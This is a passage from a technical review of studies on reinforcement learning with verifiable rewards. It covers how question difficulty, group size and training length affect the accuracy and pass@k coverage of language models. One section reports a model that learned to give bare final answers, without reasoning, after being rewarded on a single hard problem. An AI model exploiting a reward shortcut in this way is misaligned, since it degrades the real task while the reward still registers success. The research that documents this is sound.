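| DeepCoder-1.5B | DeepSeek's distilled Qwen-1.5B | RLVR | 0.125 | 45.5 |
| GT-Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-8B-Base | RLVR | 0.042 | 79.9 |
| Polaris-4B | Qwen3-4B | RLVR | 0.052 | 79.3 |
| DeepSeek's distilled Qwen-1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Supervised | 12.73 | 2.8 |
| Klear-Reasoner-8B-SFT | Qwen3-8B-Base | Supervised | 17.95 | 69.5 |

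The linear version matches all four RLVR models closely and both supervised models poorly. The dot products between gradients also hardly changed during RLVR. The last column separates the two groups less clearly, because more parameters stayed unchanged in one supervised model than in two of the RLVR models.

A linear approximation is accurate for any small enough change, so the table may partly reflect how much training each model received. DeepSeek's distilled model, for example, learned from about 800,000 answers. The figures show that RLVR, as developers usually run it, changes a model little, but they don't establish that this is why hard questions improve slowly. Nguyen and colleagues also found smaller gradients on harder questions, but this would happen whether or not training is lazy, because mixed groups are rare on those questions.

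### A toy experiment with handwritten digits

Nguyen and colleagues also ran an experiment with controlled pretraining data. They pretrained a network to recognise handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard image dataset, but made some digits rarer than others. The *i*-th most common digit appeared with a frequency proportional to *i*^−β. At β = 1.2, the most common digit makes up about 41% of the images and the rarest about 2.6%. They then trained the network with GRPO, rewarding it for naming the right digit. One training set had more of the digits that were common in pretraining, another had more of the rare ones, and a third had equal numbers of each digit.

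Coverage fell when the training set favoured common digits or contained all digits equally. When the set favoured rare digits, coverage first rose and then fell, because the network became steadily worse at the common ones. A network that began GRPO with random parameters lost no coverage. With more uneven pretraining data, the network took longer to learn the rare digits, and fewer of its parameters changed.

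The comparison with the random network is weaker evidence than it seems, because a network that gives each digit a 10% chance starts with a pass@32 of about 97% from guessing alone. Uneven pretraining also gives rare digits poorer representations while lowering the initial success rate on them, and the lower success rate alone would delay learning.

### Splitting MATH by difficulty

In the main experiment, Nguyen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on different parts of the MATH training set for 512 steps, with 16 rollouts per question. They repeated part of the experiment with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. The table shows pass@128 in percent.

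| Training questions | Qwen: OlympiadBench | Qwen: Minerva | Qwen: MATH500 | Llama: OlympiadBench | Llama: Minerva | Llama: MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 68.77 | 53.91 | 94.31 | 61.01 | 51.37 | 91.30 |
| All | 67.87 | 48.83 | 93.24 | 50.36 | 51.04 | 83.4 |
| Hard only | 69.87 | 52.98 | 94.51 | 57.8 | 51.61 | 89.1 |
| Easy only | 66.38 | 49.18 | 92.47 | – | – | – |

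Nguyen and colleagues conclude that training on hard questions improves coverage, but the evidence for an improvement over the base model is weak. Hard-only training beat the base Qwen model by 1.1 points on OlympiadBench and by 0.2 points on MATH500, which is one question out of 500, and it did worse on Minerva. On Llama, it scored two to three points below the base model on two of the three tests. The researchers ran each configuration only once because their computing budget was limited, and they give no error bars. In Yang's tests, even 1,000 questions were too few to confirm a two-point loss.

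The claim that hard-only training loses less coverage than the alternatives has better support. Hard-only training scored higher than full-data training in all six comparisons and higher than easy-only training in all three. But the three tests of each model use the same training runs, so one lucky or unlucky run would affect all three.

The researchers report that success rates on the hard questions barely rise even when the model trains only on them, but this is partly due to how they chose those questions. They first trained the model on all of MATH, discarded the questions it still never solved, and sorted the rest by its success rate after that training. A question that rose from 2% to 70% would therefore count as fairly easy, and the hard set consists of questions on which RLVR had already brought little improvement.

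### What longer training does

Nguyen and colleagues continued the hard-only run from 512 to 2,048 steps, expecting the model to leave the lazy regime. The linear approximation began to break down, but MATH500 accuracy and overall pass@128 both fell because the model was forgetting how to solve easy questions.

On questions that the base model had never solved, pass@128 rose steadily over the same period. Chance accounts for some of that rise, but it would also help full-data training, which brought much less improvement, so the gain from training on hard questions seems real.

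An overall score can easily hide such a gain. The base model solves about 472 of the 500 questions in MATH500 within 128 attempts. If training enabled it to solve a third of the remaining 28 but made it fail 2% of those it had solved, the two changes would cancel out. A model that starts with few solved questions on a test has fewer to lose, and Nguyen and colleagues suggest that this is why long training runs have increased coverage on unfamiliar tasks but not in ordinary mathematics.

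In *Difficulty-Adaptive Tree-Structured Policy Optimization for Expanding Reasoning Coverage in RLVR*, Yu, Jang and Yu (2026) compare nine GRPO runs with the same Qwen model. They sampled 12 answers to each MATH question and classed it as easy if 9 to 11 were correct, medium if 5 to 8 were, and hard if 1 to 4 were. Each run used 1,400 questions of a single difficulty, with groups of 4, 8 or 16 rollouts. Larger groups raised average accuracy slightly at every difficulty, but they lowered pass@256 when the model trained on easy questions and raised it when the model trained on hard ones. With medium questions, pass@256 was highest at eight rollouts.

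Yu and colleagues present this as an effect of group size, but the number of updates changed too. They kept each batch at 256 rollouts and made five passes through the questions, so groups of 4 gave about 110 updates and groups of 16 gave about 440. The results may mean that more training on easy questions reduces coverage, while more training on hard questions increases it, at least at first.

Their explanation is that training on easy questions makes success more uneven. For a given average success rate, pass@k is highest when every question has the same rate, and they write pass@k as this maximum minus a penalty for unevenness. The formula is exact, but it only describes the loss of coverage, not its cause. They also approximate the penalty using the variance of the success rates, which does not work for large *k*. With an average success rate of 0.4, the approximate penalty is practically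 zero at *k* = 256, however uneven the rates are.

### Hard questions and accuracy

Pikus, Tiwari and Ye (2025) make the strongest case for training on hard questions in *Hard Examples Are All You Need*. They asked which questions a developer should label if the budget covers only a tenth of the training set. For GSM8K, they estimated difficulty from five answers per question. The table shows the gain in accuracy, in points, and, in brackets, the share of groups that contained both right and wrong answers.

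| Model | Easiest tenth | Middle tenth | Hardest tenth | Random tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 3.5 (4%) | 26.7 (25%) | 34.2 (34%) | 29.5 (19%) |
| Qwen3-14B | 8.3 (8%) | 24.3 (19%) | 39.4 (30%) | 34.9 (18%) |
| Phi-4 | 14.9 (7%) | 28.5 (23%) | 37.3 (40%) | 36.2 (22%) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 36.5 (21%) | 39.4 (42%) | 40.3 (55%) | 39.4 (39%) |

Training on the hardest tenth of the questions worked best for every model, but a random tenth was only one to five points behind. The clearest result is that the easiest questions are a poor choice for a model that already solves them nearly every time, because they produce so few groups with both right and wrong answers. Llama was weaker to begin with and still made mistakes on its easiest questions, and the choice of questions made little difference for it.

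These "hard" questions are also not very hard. In a related experiment, Qwen3-4B solved 409 of 1,000 GSM8K questions less than a quarter of the time, which is surprisingly many for a model of its strength on grade-school arithmetic. Some of the failures may have been due to format or length, which are easier to correct than gaps in ability. Pikus and colleagues also report that only training on the hardest tenth improved results on AIME 2025, but that test had 15 questions, so the rise in pass@8 from 33.3% to 40.0% represents one more question solved.

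*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) reports nearly the opposite. The model attempted each MATH question eight times. Questions it solved every time were classed as easy, and those it never solved as hard. The table shows average accuracy, in percent, on five mathematics tests.

| Training questions | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | DeepSeek-Math-7B |
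|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 30.9 | 36.1 | 21.3 |
| All | 37.6 | 46.7 | 20.8 |
| Easy only | 33.6 | 43.0 | 20.8 |
| Medium only | 38.1 | 47.6 | 21.3 |
| Hard only | 31.9 | 35.5 | 19.7 |

Training on medium questions alone worked about as well as training on the full set. Its average score was higher, but by too little to mean much, because AIME 2024 has 30 questions and counts for a fifth of the average, so one question changes the average by 0.67 points. Training on hard questions alone was clearly worse for both Qwen models.

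The researchers then trained the smaller Qwen model on one question at a time. Training on a single easy or medium question usually kept accuracy steady or raised it, but the effects of single hard questions were very mixed. On one hard geometry problem, the model had earned its reward by writing only the final answer. After 58 updates on this problem, its average answer had shrunk from 511 tokens to 46, and its accuracy on MATH500 had dropped from 65.0% to 48.4%. GRPO had reinforced a lucky answer, and the model began to answer other questions without reasoning too.

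The researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's internal activity down into many features, only a few of which are active at once. Hard-only training strengthened 35 features that the other kinds of training did not, compared with five for easy-only training and four for medium-only. In sample answers, the features that hard-only training strengthened often responded to filler text, such as linking words and forms of "to be", or to the letters that name points in geometry. It also weakened features associated with reasoning. These changes fit the drop in accuracy, but the researchers inferred what each feature does from the tokens that activate it. A feature for point letters could also grow stronger simply because the hard set contains more geometry.

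Small models may gain nothing from hard problems, even when these are mixed with easier ones. In *Limits of Difficulty Scaling*, Yadav, Yadav and Goyal (2026) trained Qwen2.5 models on MATH problems from either levels 1 to 3 or all five levels.

| Parameters | Accuracy, levels 1–3 (%) | Accuracy, levels 1–5 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 21.5 | 18.7 |
| 1.5 billion | 38.4 | 36.6 |
| 3 billion | 46.9 | 47.0 |

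The easier problems made up only about 45% of the data. Yadav and colleagues conclude that hard problems add noise that small models cannot learn from. As a check, they trained the 1.5-billion-parameter model on a random 45% of the full set, and it did even worse. But the random set contained fewer than half of the easy problems, so the result may only show that easy problems help.

Their scoring may have added to the noise. A wrong answer to a level-5 problem lost 2.3 points, while an answer the program could not read lost at least 6, so a group with no correct rollout could still change the model by reinforcing wrong answers in the right format. With four rollouts per question and a limit of 768 tokens, groups with no correct rollout must have been common at level 5. For the 1.5-billion-parameter model, the harm from hard problems also nearly disappeared on test questions with numerical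 answers, where the gap was 0.4 points.

### Transfer from easy questions to hard ones

If easy questions alone can match the full set, some of what a model learns from them must carry over to harder ones. Zhao, Meterez and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Echo Chamber* using one-billion-parameter models that they had pretrained themselves, so they knew exactly what the models had seen. After PPO training on GSM8K, accuracy on the harder MATH500 rose from about 33% to 44% for models whose pretraining data included a large set of synthetic problems resembling those in MATH. For a model pretrained without such problems, it rose from 4.8% to 9.6%. On the still harder AIME, pass@64 improved but accuracy barely changed.

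During training, the models also converged on one of the answer formats from their pretraining data, usually the one that worked best. This can help with hard questions as well as easy ones, but only if the method that suits the easy questions also suits the hard ones. The Qwen models lost their code-based solutions on Minerva through the same mechanism.

Yadav and colleagues report that a model with 1.5 billion parameters did better on MATH when trained on GSM8K than when trained on MATH itself. The GSM8K model solved 44.6% of the MATH problems with numerical answers, while the model trained on all five levels of MATH solved 39.0%. But the GSM8K run also had twice as many passes through its data, a learning rate about three times as high and a weaker KL penalty, any of which could explain the difference. At 0.5 billion parameters, the GSM8K model did worse than the MATH model.

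Transfer can be very strong when a model has to learn how to act in an environment. In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on tasks such as shopping on a website or crafting items in a game. They split the tasks by the model's initial average score. The table shows scores on the hard test tasks.

| Environment | Base model | Easy tasks only | Hard tasks only |
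|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop (online shopping) | 17.4 | 77.5 | 81.4 |
| SearchQA (web search) | 10.4 | 21.1 | 27.0 |
| TextCraft (crafting game) | 16.0 | 47.4 | 57.3 |
| ALFWorld (household tasks) | 21.4 | 89.7 | 94.6 |
| BabyAI (grid world) | 47.9 | 76.1 | 77.9 |

Training only on easy tasks produced 88% of the total gain from training on hard ones. With a smaller model, training on easy tasks improved performance on hard tasks more than training on hard tasks did in two of the five environments. Gains in environments the model had not trained in were much smaller, averaging at most seven points for the larger model, so most of what carried over from easy tasks to hard ones was probably knowledge of how the particular environment works.

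In mathematics, transfer weakens as the gap in difficulty grows. *OMEGA* (2025) reports that training on problems from the two lowest levels of complexity improved results at the third level, but that the gains levelled off on more complex problems. *Easy Samples Are All You Need* (2026) reports improvements of up to 12.1% from a method that uses labelled answers for only a tenth of the data, all of them for easy questions, and then continues with self-training. The result is therefore better evidence of how few labelled answers a developer needs than of what easy questions alone can teach.

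### Why the results differ

The studies differ most in what they count as a hard question.

| Study | Hard questions | Measure | Effect of hard questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nguyen and colleagues | Low but non-zero success rate after RLVR | Pass@128 | Better than easy-only or full data |
| Yu and colleagues | 1–4 correct answers out of 12 | Pass@256 | Coverage rose with larger groups and more updates |
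| Pikus and colleagues | Lowest tenth by success rate | Accuracy | Largest gains |
| *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* | 0 correct answers out of 8 | Accuracy | Little gain or a loss |
| Yadav and colleagues | MATH levels 4 and 5 | Accuracy | No gain from adding them |
| Xi and colleagues | Tasks with lower initial scores | Average score | Usually best on hard tasks |

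A question with a success rate of 8% is hard by the 10% cut-off that Chen and colleagues use for unlearnable questions. It has a 49% chance of at least one correct answer in eight attempts, which would make it medium. Qu and colleagues would call it easy, because they reserve "hard" for problems that a model fails even in a large number of attempts. The strength of the training signal therefore depends on which questions count as hard. With eight rollouts, a question in the middle of Yu and colleagues' hard range produces both correct and incorrect answers about 85% of the time, while one with a success rate of 2% does so 15% of the time.

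The feature-level study shows the effect of the cut-off within a single set-up, because it also included training on questions that the model had failed in one, two or four attempts. The seven-billion-parameter Qwen model had an average accuracy of 36.1% before training. After training, it averaged 42.0%, 39.2% and 37.7% with these three cut-offs, and 35.5% with questions it had failed eight times. The effect of hard-only training therefore ranged from a gain of 5.9 points to a loss of 0.6, depending on how many failures made a question "hard".

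Pikus and colleagues also measured accuracy, but their results disagree with that study's because of the cut-off. Easy questions look better in some papers than in others because the papers use different measures. In Nguyen and colleagues' experiments, training only on easy questions gave the lowest coverage on two of three tests, but accuracy alone would not show such a loss.

The results also depend on how long training lasts. In the feature-level study, the full-data run lasted only 58 updates, which gives a question with a success rate near zero little time to improve. Nguyen and colleagues' hard-only model had 512 updates in which to benefit, but by 2,048 updates it had lost more on easy questions than it had gained on hard ones. Mixing in easy questions might prevent that loss, but in Qu and colleagues' experiments it slowed progress on the hard ones.

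## When reinforcement learning solves questions the base model could not

On standard mathematics tests, even well-chosen training questions change coverage by only a few points. Experiments on other tasks found far larger gains. In one, a model that had failed every test puzzle in 128 attempts learned to solve them all. Such gains appeared mainly on tasks that barely appeared in the pretraining data, and they required either partial credit for incomplete solutions or slightly easier questions in the training data. On more familiar tests, RLVR also lets models solve some questions they previously could not, but they usually lose the ability to solve a larger number.

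### Long training on varied tasks

Most RLVR experiments stop after a few hundred updates, and *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) repeats the criticism that this is too few for a model to find new ways of reasoning. In *ProRL* (2025), Liu, Diao and colleagues at NVIDIA trained DeepSeek's distilled Qwen-1.5B, which could already reason at length, for thousands of updates on tasks that included mathematics, programming and logic puzzles. They reported that coverage grew most on the tasks where the base model was weakest.

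Long runs tend to become unstable. ProRL uses a KL penalty, which keeps the model near a reference copy of itself, and the team periodically replaced that copy with the current model so that training could progress. *Scaling Up RL* (2025), a related paper from the same group, reports that when the team let a run continue, scores on programming problems suddenly dropped in one case. In others, progress stopped while the model's distance from the reference copy rose sharply. Resetting the reference copy and the optimiser restored stability, but not indefinitely. NVIDIA's *Breaking Through Reinforcement Learning Training Limits with Scaling Rollouts in BroRL* reports that ProRL's gains shrank after thousands of steps, and that performance then stagnated or began to fall.

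Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash?*, compared the ProRL models with their base model question by question. Four of the eight researchers had also worked on ProRL. For most models, they sampled 1,024 to 16,384 answers per question, depending on the test, and counted the questions each model solved at least once.

| Trained model | Solved by both models | Gained | Lost | Solved by neither |
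|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL 1.5B, version 2: mathematics | 1,349 | 9 | 62 | 127 |
| ProRL 1.5B, version 2: other tests | 1,039 | 39 | 113 | 666 |
| AceReason-Nemotron 7B | 2,715 | 28 | 56 | 605 |
| Skywork-OR1 7B | 2,685 | 26 | 86 | 607 |
| AceReason-Nemotron 14B | 2,418 | 8 | 23 | 501 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus 14B | 2,474 | 16 | 23 | 437 |
| OLMo-2 1B (256 answers per question) | 761 | 83 | 104 | 599 |

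After ProRL training, the model could solve 48 questions that the base model could not, but it could no longer solve 175 that the base model could. Wu and colleagues describe this as an "invisible leash", where RLVR makes a model more reliable on questions it can already solve but causes it to lose access to other correct solutions.

Part of the imbalance arises because the base model solved 2,563 questions and failed only 841, so more questions could be lost than gained. ProRL lost 6.8% of the solved questions and gained 5.7% of the unsolved ones. The net loss is still too large to explain by chance, which would produce about as many gains as losses. But for Phi-4-reasoning-plus and OLMo-2, the numbers of gains and losses are close enough that chance could explain the difference.

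The totals also combine very different results across tasks. On a hard graph-colouring puzzle, ProRL's accuracy was 96%, against 12% for the base model, but both solved every question when given 2,048 attempts. On three other puzzle tasks, including BoxNet, ProRL kept its lead in coverage up to the largest number of attempts. On a task that involves counting animals' legs, ProRL led the base model by 28% to 4% with one attempt but trailed it by 30% to 40% with 1,024. Long training therefore extended coverage on a few puzzle tasks, as Liu and colleagues had reported, but not on most of the tests.

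Some of the losses in mathematics may reflect fewer lucky guesses rather than lost ability. On AIME 2024, an earlier ProRL model solved 83.3% of the questions within 8,192 attempts and the base model solved 93.3%, a difference of three questions. With that many attempts, random guessing would almost certainly produce each correct answer at least once. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their checks may accept a correct answer without examining the reasoning. They also found that ProRL's final answers varied much less than the base model's, even though its next-token probabilities had become less concentrated on average, so it probably made fewer lucky guesses.

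### A family of puzzles learned from zero

In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) provide the clearest case of a model learning to do something it could not do before. They wrote puzzles based on Manufactoria, a 2010 game in which players build factories that sort robots by the coloured tape they carry. They invented a small programming language for the solutions, so no model could have seen a solution in pretraining. The prompt explains the language, and a program counts as correct only if it passes every test case.

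The main experiment used a single family of puzzles, in which the program must accept tapes that contain a given pattern of colours, with 742 puzzles for training and 100 for testing. The base model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, solved none of the test puzzles in 128 attempts at each, so its average success rate was below about 0.02% with 95% confidence.

The researchers tried three kinds of reward:

1. **Full solutions only.** GRPO made no progress, because every rollout failed and scored the same.
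2. **Partial credit.** When the reward was the share of test cases passed, the model improved for about 100 steps and then levelled off. It still wrote almost no fully correct programs.
3. **Partial credit, then full solutions only.** Starting from the model trained with partial credit, they switched back to rewarding only complete solutions. The share of correct programs stayed below 1% for about 450 steps, then rose abruptly to nearly 100%.

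The final model solved the whole test set. Sun and colleagues call the jump "grokking", meaning sudden generalisation after a long period without visible progress.

The plateau is consistent with hard questions giving a weak training signal. Each update used 768 rollouts. At a success rate of 0.01%, the model writes a correct program about once every 13 updates, while at 0.5% it writes about four per update. Progress therefore speeds up as the success rate rises. Anyone who stopped training after 300 steps would have concluded that the model could not learn these puzzles.

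The puzzles also had an advantage over most hard mathematics questions because one general method solves the whole family. A correct program for one colour pattern therefore teaches the model something about all the others. Sun and colleagues point out that in a large mixed training set, a model would rarely meet any one kind of hard problem often enough to get through such a plateau.

Partial credit was not enough on a harder family of Manufactoria puzzles. The share of test cases passed rose modestly and then levelled off, and the model never wrote a correct program. Designed curricula could replace partial credit, but only when the intermediate puzzles resembled the target ones.

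The researchers trained the same base model on 6,000 basic problems to see how far new skills transfer. Each problem requires writing a program that simulates bouncing balls. The base model could already solve a few of them. Accuracy on the training problems jumped to about 70% near step 200.

| Test problems | Solved after training (%) |
|---|---|
| Basic, as in training | 70–85 |
| Easy | 50–75 |
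| Medium | 15–50 |
| Hard | below 10 |
| New combinations of trained features | 60–70 |
| New kinds of motion | near 0 |

Before training, the model solved almost none of the new combinations, such as a moving container with gravity. Sun and colleagues suggest that code makes this kind of transfer easier because a program can join two pieces of simulation that the model has learned separately. The new kinds of motion, such as a ball that repeats the same path forever, needed a different idea, which the model did not learn in training.

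### Just outside the range of pretraining

Nobody outside a public model's developer knows exactly what was in its pretraining data, so an ability that seems new after reinforcement learning may be one the model already had but rarely used. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, avoided this problem by pretraining their own 100-million-parameter models on 10 billion tokens of synthetic word problems. In their main experiment, every pretraining problem took 2 to 10 arithmetic operations to solve.

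They then ran GRPO on 200,000 samples from one of four ranges: 7–10, 9–12, 11–14 or 17–20 operations. An answer counted as correct only if the result and every intermediate step were right, which rules out lucky guesses.

- **Test problems with 2–10 operations.** Accuracy rose, but pass@128 did not, whichever range the model trained on.
- **Test problems with 11–14 operations.** The base model solved some of these within 128 attempts. Training on the same range raised pass@128.
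- **Test problems with 15–20 operations.** The base model solved almost none. Training on problems with 11–14 operations raised pass@128 here too, although the test problems were longer than any in the training set.

The largest gain in pass@128 was 42%. Gains disappeared when the training problems were too easy or too far beyond the base model's ability. Zhang and colleagues conclude that RLVR extends a model's abilities only if pretraining has left room for improvement and the training questions lie at the "edge of competence", where the model usually fails but sometimes succeeds.

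They use this to reconcile the conflicting studies. In their view, Yue and colleagues found no gain in coverage because they tested mathematics and code, which pretraining covers heavily, while the studies that found large gains used unfamiliar synthetic tasks. This is plausible, but their result for 2–10 operations supports it only weakly, because the base model already solved nearly all of those problems within 128 attempts, which left pass@128 almost no room to rise. The experiment also does not explain why coverage falls in some models.

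Another experiment tested how much exposure to a word problem's setting, such as animals in a zoo or teachers in a school, the base model needs from pretraining. Pretraining included problems of up to 20 operations in one setting, but only two-operation problems in another. RLVR then trained the model equally on both settings. When the second setting made up none or 0.1% of the pretraining data, RLVR failed to extend the longer reasoning to it. With 1%, the model learned to solve even 20-operation problems there. RLVR could evidently combine a familiar skill with a slightly familiar setting, but not with one that was absent or nearly absent from pretraining. Although 1% is a small share, it was still about 100 million of the 10 billion tokens.

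### How easier questions make harder ones learnable

Zhang and colleagues chose the best range of difficulty by hand. Huang, Wen and colleagues argue in *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (2026) that training on a mixture of difficulties can have the same effect without a schedule, as long as difficulty rises smoothly across the mixture.

Their theory concerns problems in which a model must apply *L* operations in the right order. The model already performs each single operation almost perfectly, but it has to learn which operation comes next. Let Δ be the probability that it moves to the correct next state, minus the probability that it moves to any one unrelated state. If there are *d* possible final states, the expected reward is approximately

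1/*d* + (1 − 1/*d*) Δ^*L*,

where 1/*d* is the chance of a lucky guess. The strength of the training signal is proportional to

Δ^*L* (1 − Δ).

The signal is weak when the model almost never completes the whole chain, and weak again when it has almost nothing left to learn.

| Δ | Signal, 5 steps | Signal, 15 steps | Signal, 45 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.016 | 0.00002 | practically 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.059 | 0.021 | 0.0009 |
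| 0.99 | 0.010 | 0.009 | 0.006 |

At Δ = 0.5, a model that trains only on 45-step problems learns nothing in any realistic time. If the training set also contains 5-step and 15-step problems, training on the 5-step problems raises Δ until the 15-step problems give a useful signal, and training on those then helps with the 45-step problems.

The table simplifies by using the same Δ for every length. A longer problem lists more operations to choose from, so Δ is lower on long problems than on short ones at the same point in training. This is why gaps in difficulty matter. If the next length is only slightly greater, problems of that length begin to give a signal while the shorter ones are still improving the model. If it is much greater, the model has to become nearly perfect on the short problems first. By then 1 − Δ is close to zero on them, so improvement is very slow and training plateaus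 for a long time before a sudden jump.

Huang and colleagues tested the prediction by training models to multiply two *N*-digit numbers. When Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct trained on a single length, its accuracy exceeded 90% within 100 steps for three or four digits, but stayed at zero for five digits throughout 1,000 steps. When it trained on a mixture of every length from three to nine digits, it learned the lengths one after another and made some progress even on nine. On a mixture of three, six and nine digits, its accuracy on nine stayed at zero. The comparison with Qwen3-4B-Base is harder to interpret because the mixture with larger gaps (4, 10 and 18 digits) also contained longer numbers than the mixture with smaller gaps (4, 6 and 10 digits).

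In Qu and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, adding easy problems to hard ones slowed progress on the hard ones. The results may differ because multiplying four-digit numbers uses the same skills as multiplying five-digit ones, while an easy mathematics problem may share little with a hard one. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their theory varies only the length of a problem, whereas hard problems in practice may also require rarer skills or come from a different context. They also measured accuracy rather than coverage, so the multiplication runs do not show how often the base model could have solved the longer problems given many attempts.

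### Gains that a falling average hides

A model may learn to solve some new questions even when its coverage falls overall. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* counted the questions that a model became able to solve, and those it stopped being able to solve, during a standard run. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the MATH training set for 20 passes, or 140 updates, and drew 256 answers to each of 976 questions from AIME 2025, Minerva and OlympiadBench. The base model solved 711 of these questions and failed 265.

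| Change from the base model | Questions | With at least 2 correct answers | With at least 5 correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gained by pass 2 | 70 | 27 | 3 |
| Gained by pass 20 | 38 | 17 | 3 |
| Lost by pass 20 | 152 | 91 | 32 |

The last two columns count correct answers from whichever model solved the question, and they help to separate real changes from chance. Suppose that a question's success rate has not changed, and that two sets of 256 answers contain *c* correct answers in total. The probability that all of them fall in the second set is

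C(256, *c*) / C(512, *c*),

which is 50% for one correct answer and about 3% for five. A question that the trained model solved only once is therefore very weak evidence of learning, and most of the 70 early gains were of this kind. Many questions also came and went. Over the six checkpoints that the researchers tested, 134 of the 265 unsolved questions became solvable at least once, but only 11 ever reached five correct answers.

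Although the average fell, the run probably enabled the model to solve some new questions. The evidence for losses is much stronger. Counting only changes supported by at least five correct answers, the final model gained three questions and lost 32.

Most of the drop in pass@256 came after average accuracy had nearly stopped rising. Between passes 5 and 20, average accuracy on Minerva and OlympiadBench rose from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. Wu and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they trained DeepSeek's distilled 1.5-billion-parameter model with DAPO. After 30 steps, the model had gained the ability to solve 13 OlympiadBench questions and lost the ability to solve 22. After 300 steps, it had gained 5 and lost 61 compared with the starting model.

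*The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* proposes that training has two stages. At first, the model concentrates on solutions it already finds often, and coverage shrinks. If training continues without the model concentrating too much on those solutions, it can find better ones that it rarely samples, and coverage expands. The two runs above instead had their best balance of gains and losses near the start. But they lasted only 140 and 300 updates, so they cannot rule out a later recovery like the one the paper proposes.

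*The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* suggests making longer training possible by learning only from rollouts with below-average scores. This could free some probability for rare correct answers, although Nguyen and colleagues argued that most of the freed probability goes to the answer that is already most likely.

An experiment in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* gives the idea some support. The researchers updated the model only on questions for which all eight rollouts were wrong, using an algorithm that, unlike GRPO, can learn when every rollout is wrong. Pass@256 rose above the base model's on the harder tests, whereas training only on questions with more correct rollouts lowered it. However, the model often gets all eight rollouts wrong even on questions it would solve within 256 attempts, so the gain may come partly from avoiding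 further training on easy questions.

### Whether earlier fine-tuning causes the narrowing

Many of the base models in these comparisons had already gone through supervised fine-tuning. Bansal, Mohri and colleagues argue in *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) that this fine-tuning explains the narrowing. They pretrained a one-billion-parameter model on 50 billion tokens and saved it at many points during training. From each saved version, they ran GRPO directly, supervised fine-tuning on worked solutions, or fine-tuning followed by GRPO.

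After only 4 billion tokens of pretraining, direct reinforcement learning raised accuracy on GSM8K from about 2% to about 18% and also raised pass@32. When GRPO followed fine-tuning, accuracy rose but pass@32 fell slightly. The researchers suggest that a model refines the solutions it has already seen to the training questions, and has to explore if it has seen none.

Whether GRPO appears to expand or narrow what a model can solve depends heavily on the starting point. Fine-tuning had already raised pass@32 a great deal before GRPO lowered it slightly. From about 10 billion tokens of pretraining onwards, direct GRPO reached roughly the same pass@32 as fine-tuning followed by GRPO. A barely trained model also has far more room to improve, and some of its early failures may have been due to not following instructions.

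Several other limits apply:

- The researchers measured coverage with at most 32 attempts. In Yue and colleagues' experiments, the base model often overtook the trained one only after tens or hundreds of attempts.
- For some versions saved between 4 and 10 billion tokens, GRPO failed with some random seeds, and the reported results leave out those runs.
- On the harder MATH problems, direct GRPO did less well than fine-tuning. Adding 10 billion tokens of mostly mathematical text to pretraining increased the gain from GRPO substantially, while using a model four times as large did not.

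Results from other models also contradict the claim that narrowing happens only after fine-tuning. Yue and colleagues found lower coverage after RLVR on models that had only been pretrained. Zhou and Li found that coverage rose during RLVR on OLMo-3, which had already gone through two stages of fine-tuning. Earlier fine-tuning may contribute to narrowing, but it is neither necessary nor sufficient.

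Supervised fine-tuning can widen coverage more than RLVR does. Wu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the same set of mathematics problems with either supervised fine-tuning or DAPO, an RLVR method. With 256 attempts per question, fine-tuning kept or raised coverage on all six tests, while DAPO lowered it on four. On Minerva, the DAPO model was more accurate (40.8% to 36.0%), but the fine-tuned model had much higher coverage (66.9% to 55.2%). The comparison is not quite equal, because the fine-tuned model learned from worked solutions and the DAPO model only from its own attempts.

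### Formatting first, then a little reasoning

A model can also seem to gain an ability when it has only learned to present its answers properly. Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, looked for changes inside Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct during GRPO training on mathematics. They trained one sparse autoencoder on the base model and all its later versions, so that each feature kept the same meaning across versions.

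Only about ten features changed substantially. Those that grew stronger responded mostly to arithmetic signs, the marks around formulas and the breaks between steps, while those that grew weaker responded to the content of the problem. About 86% of the strengthening happened in the first 50 training steps.

The researchers then added the strengthened features to the base model's activity without training it. The table shows how often each model gave a correct answer in the expected format, and how often it used that format whether or not the answer was correct.

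| Model | Correct and in the expected format (%) | Used the expected format (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 5.0 | 9.2 |
| Base model with added features | 19.2 | 60.0 |
| After GRPO | 17.5 | 53.3 |

Accuracy changed much less when the format did not matter, so most of the gain from this short run came from making answers readable to the checking program. The autoencoder may have missed some changes in reasoning, because the researchers trained it on activity at the end of the prompt, before the model began its answer.

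Du and colleagues also tested whether RLVR had given a related model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, any new solutions. They found 29 GSM8K problems that the base model got wrong when it always chose the most likely token, but that the trained model got right. With 64 random attempts at each, the base model solved all 29. This is a weak test of new abilities, since few of these problems were hard for the base model and its average success rate on them was already 23.5%.

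Longer training gave a different result. When the researchers restarted the Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct run from its apparent plateau and continued for 2,000 steps, accuracy measured regardless of answer format rose from 30.0% to 40.8%. Better formatting cannot explain that rise, which they describe as a modest gain in reasoning. They did not report whether the base model could ever solve the additional problems, so the gain may reflect greater reliability on problems it could already sometimes solve.

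## Methods that direct learning towards hard questions

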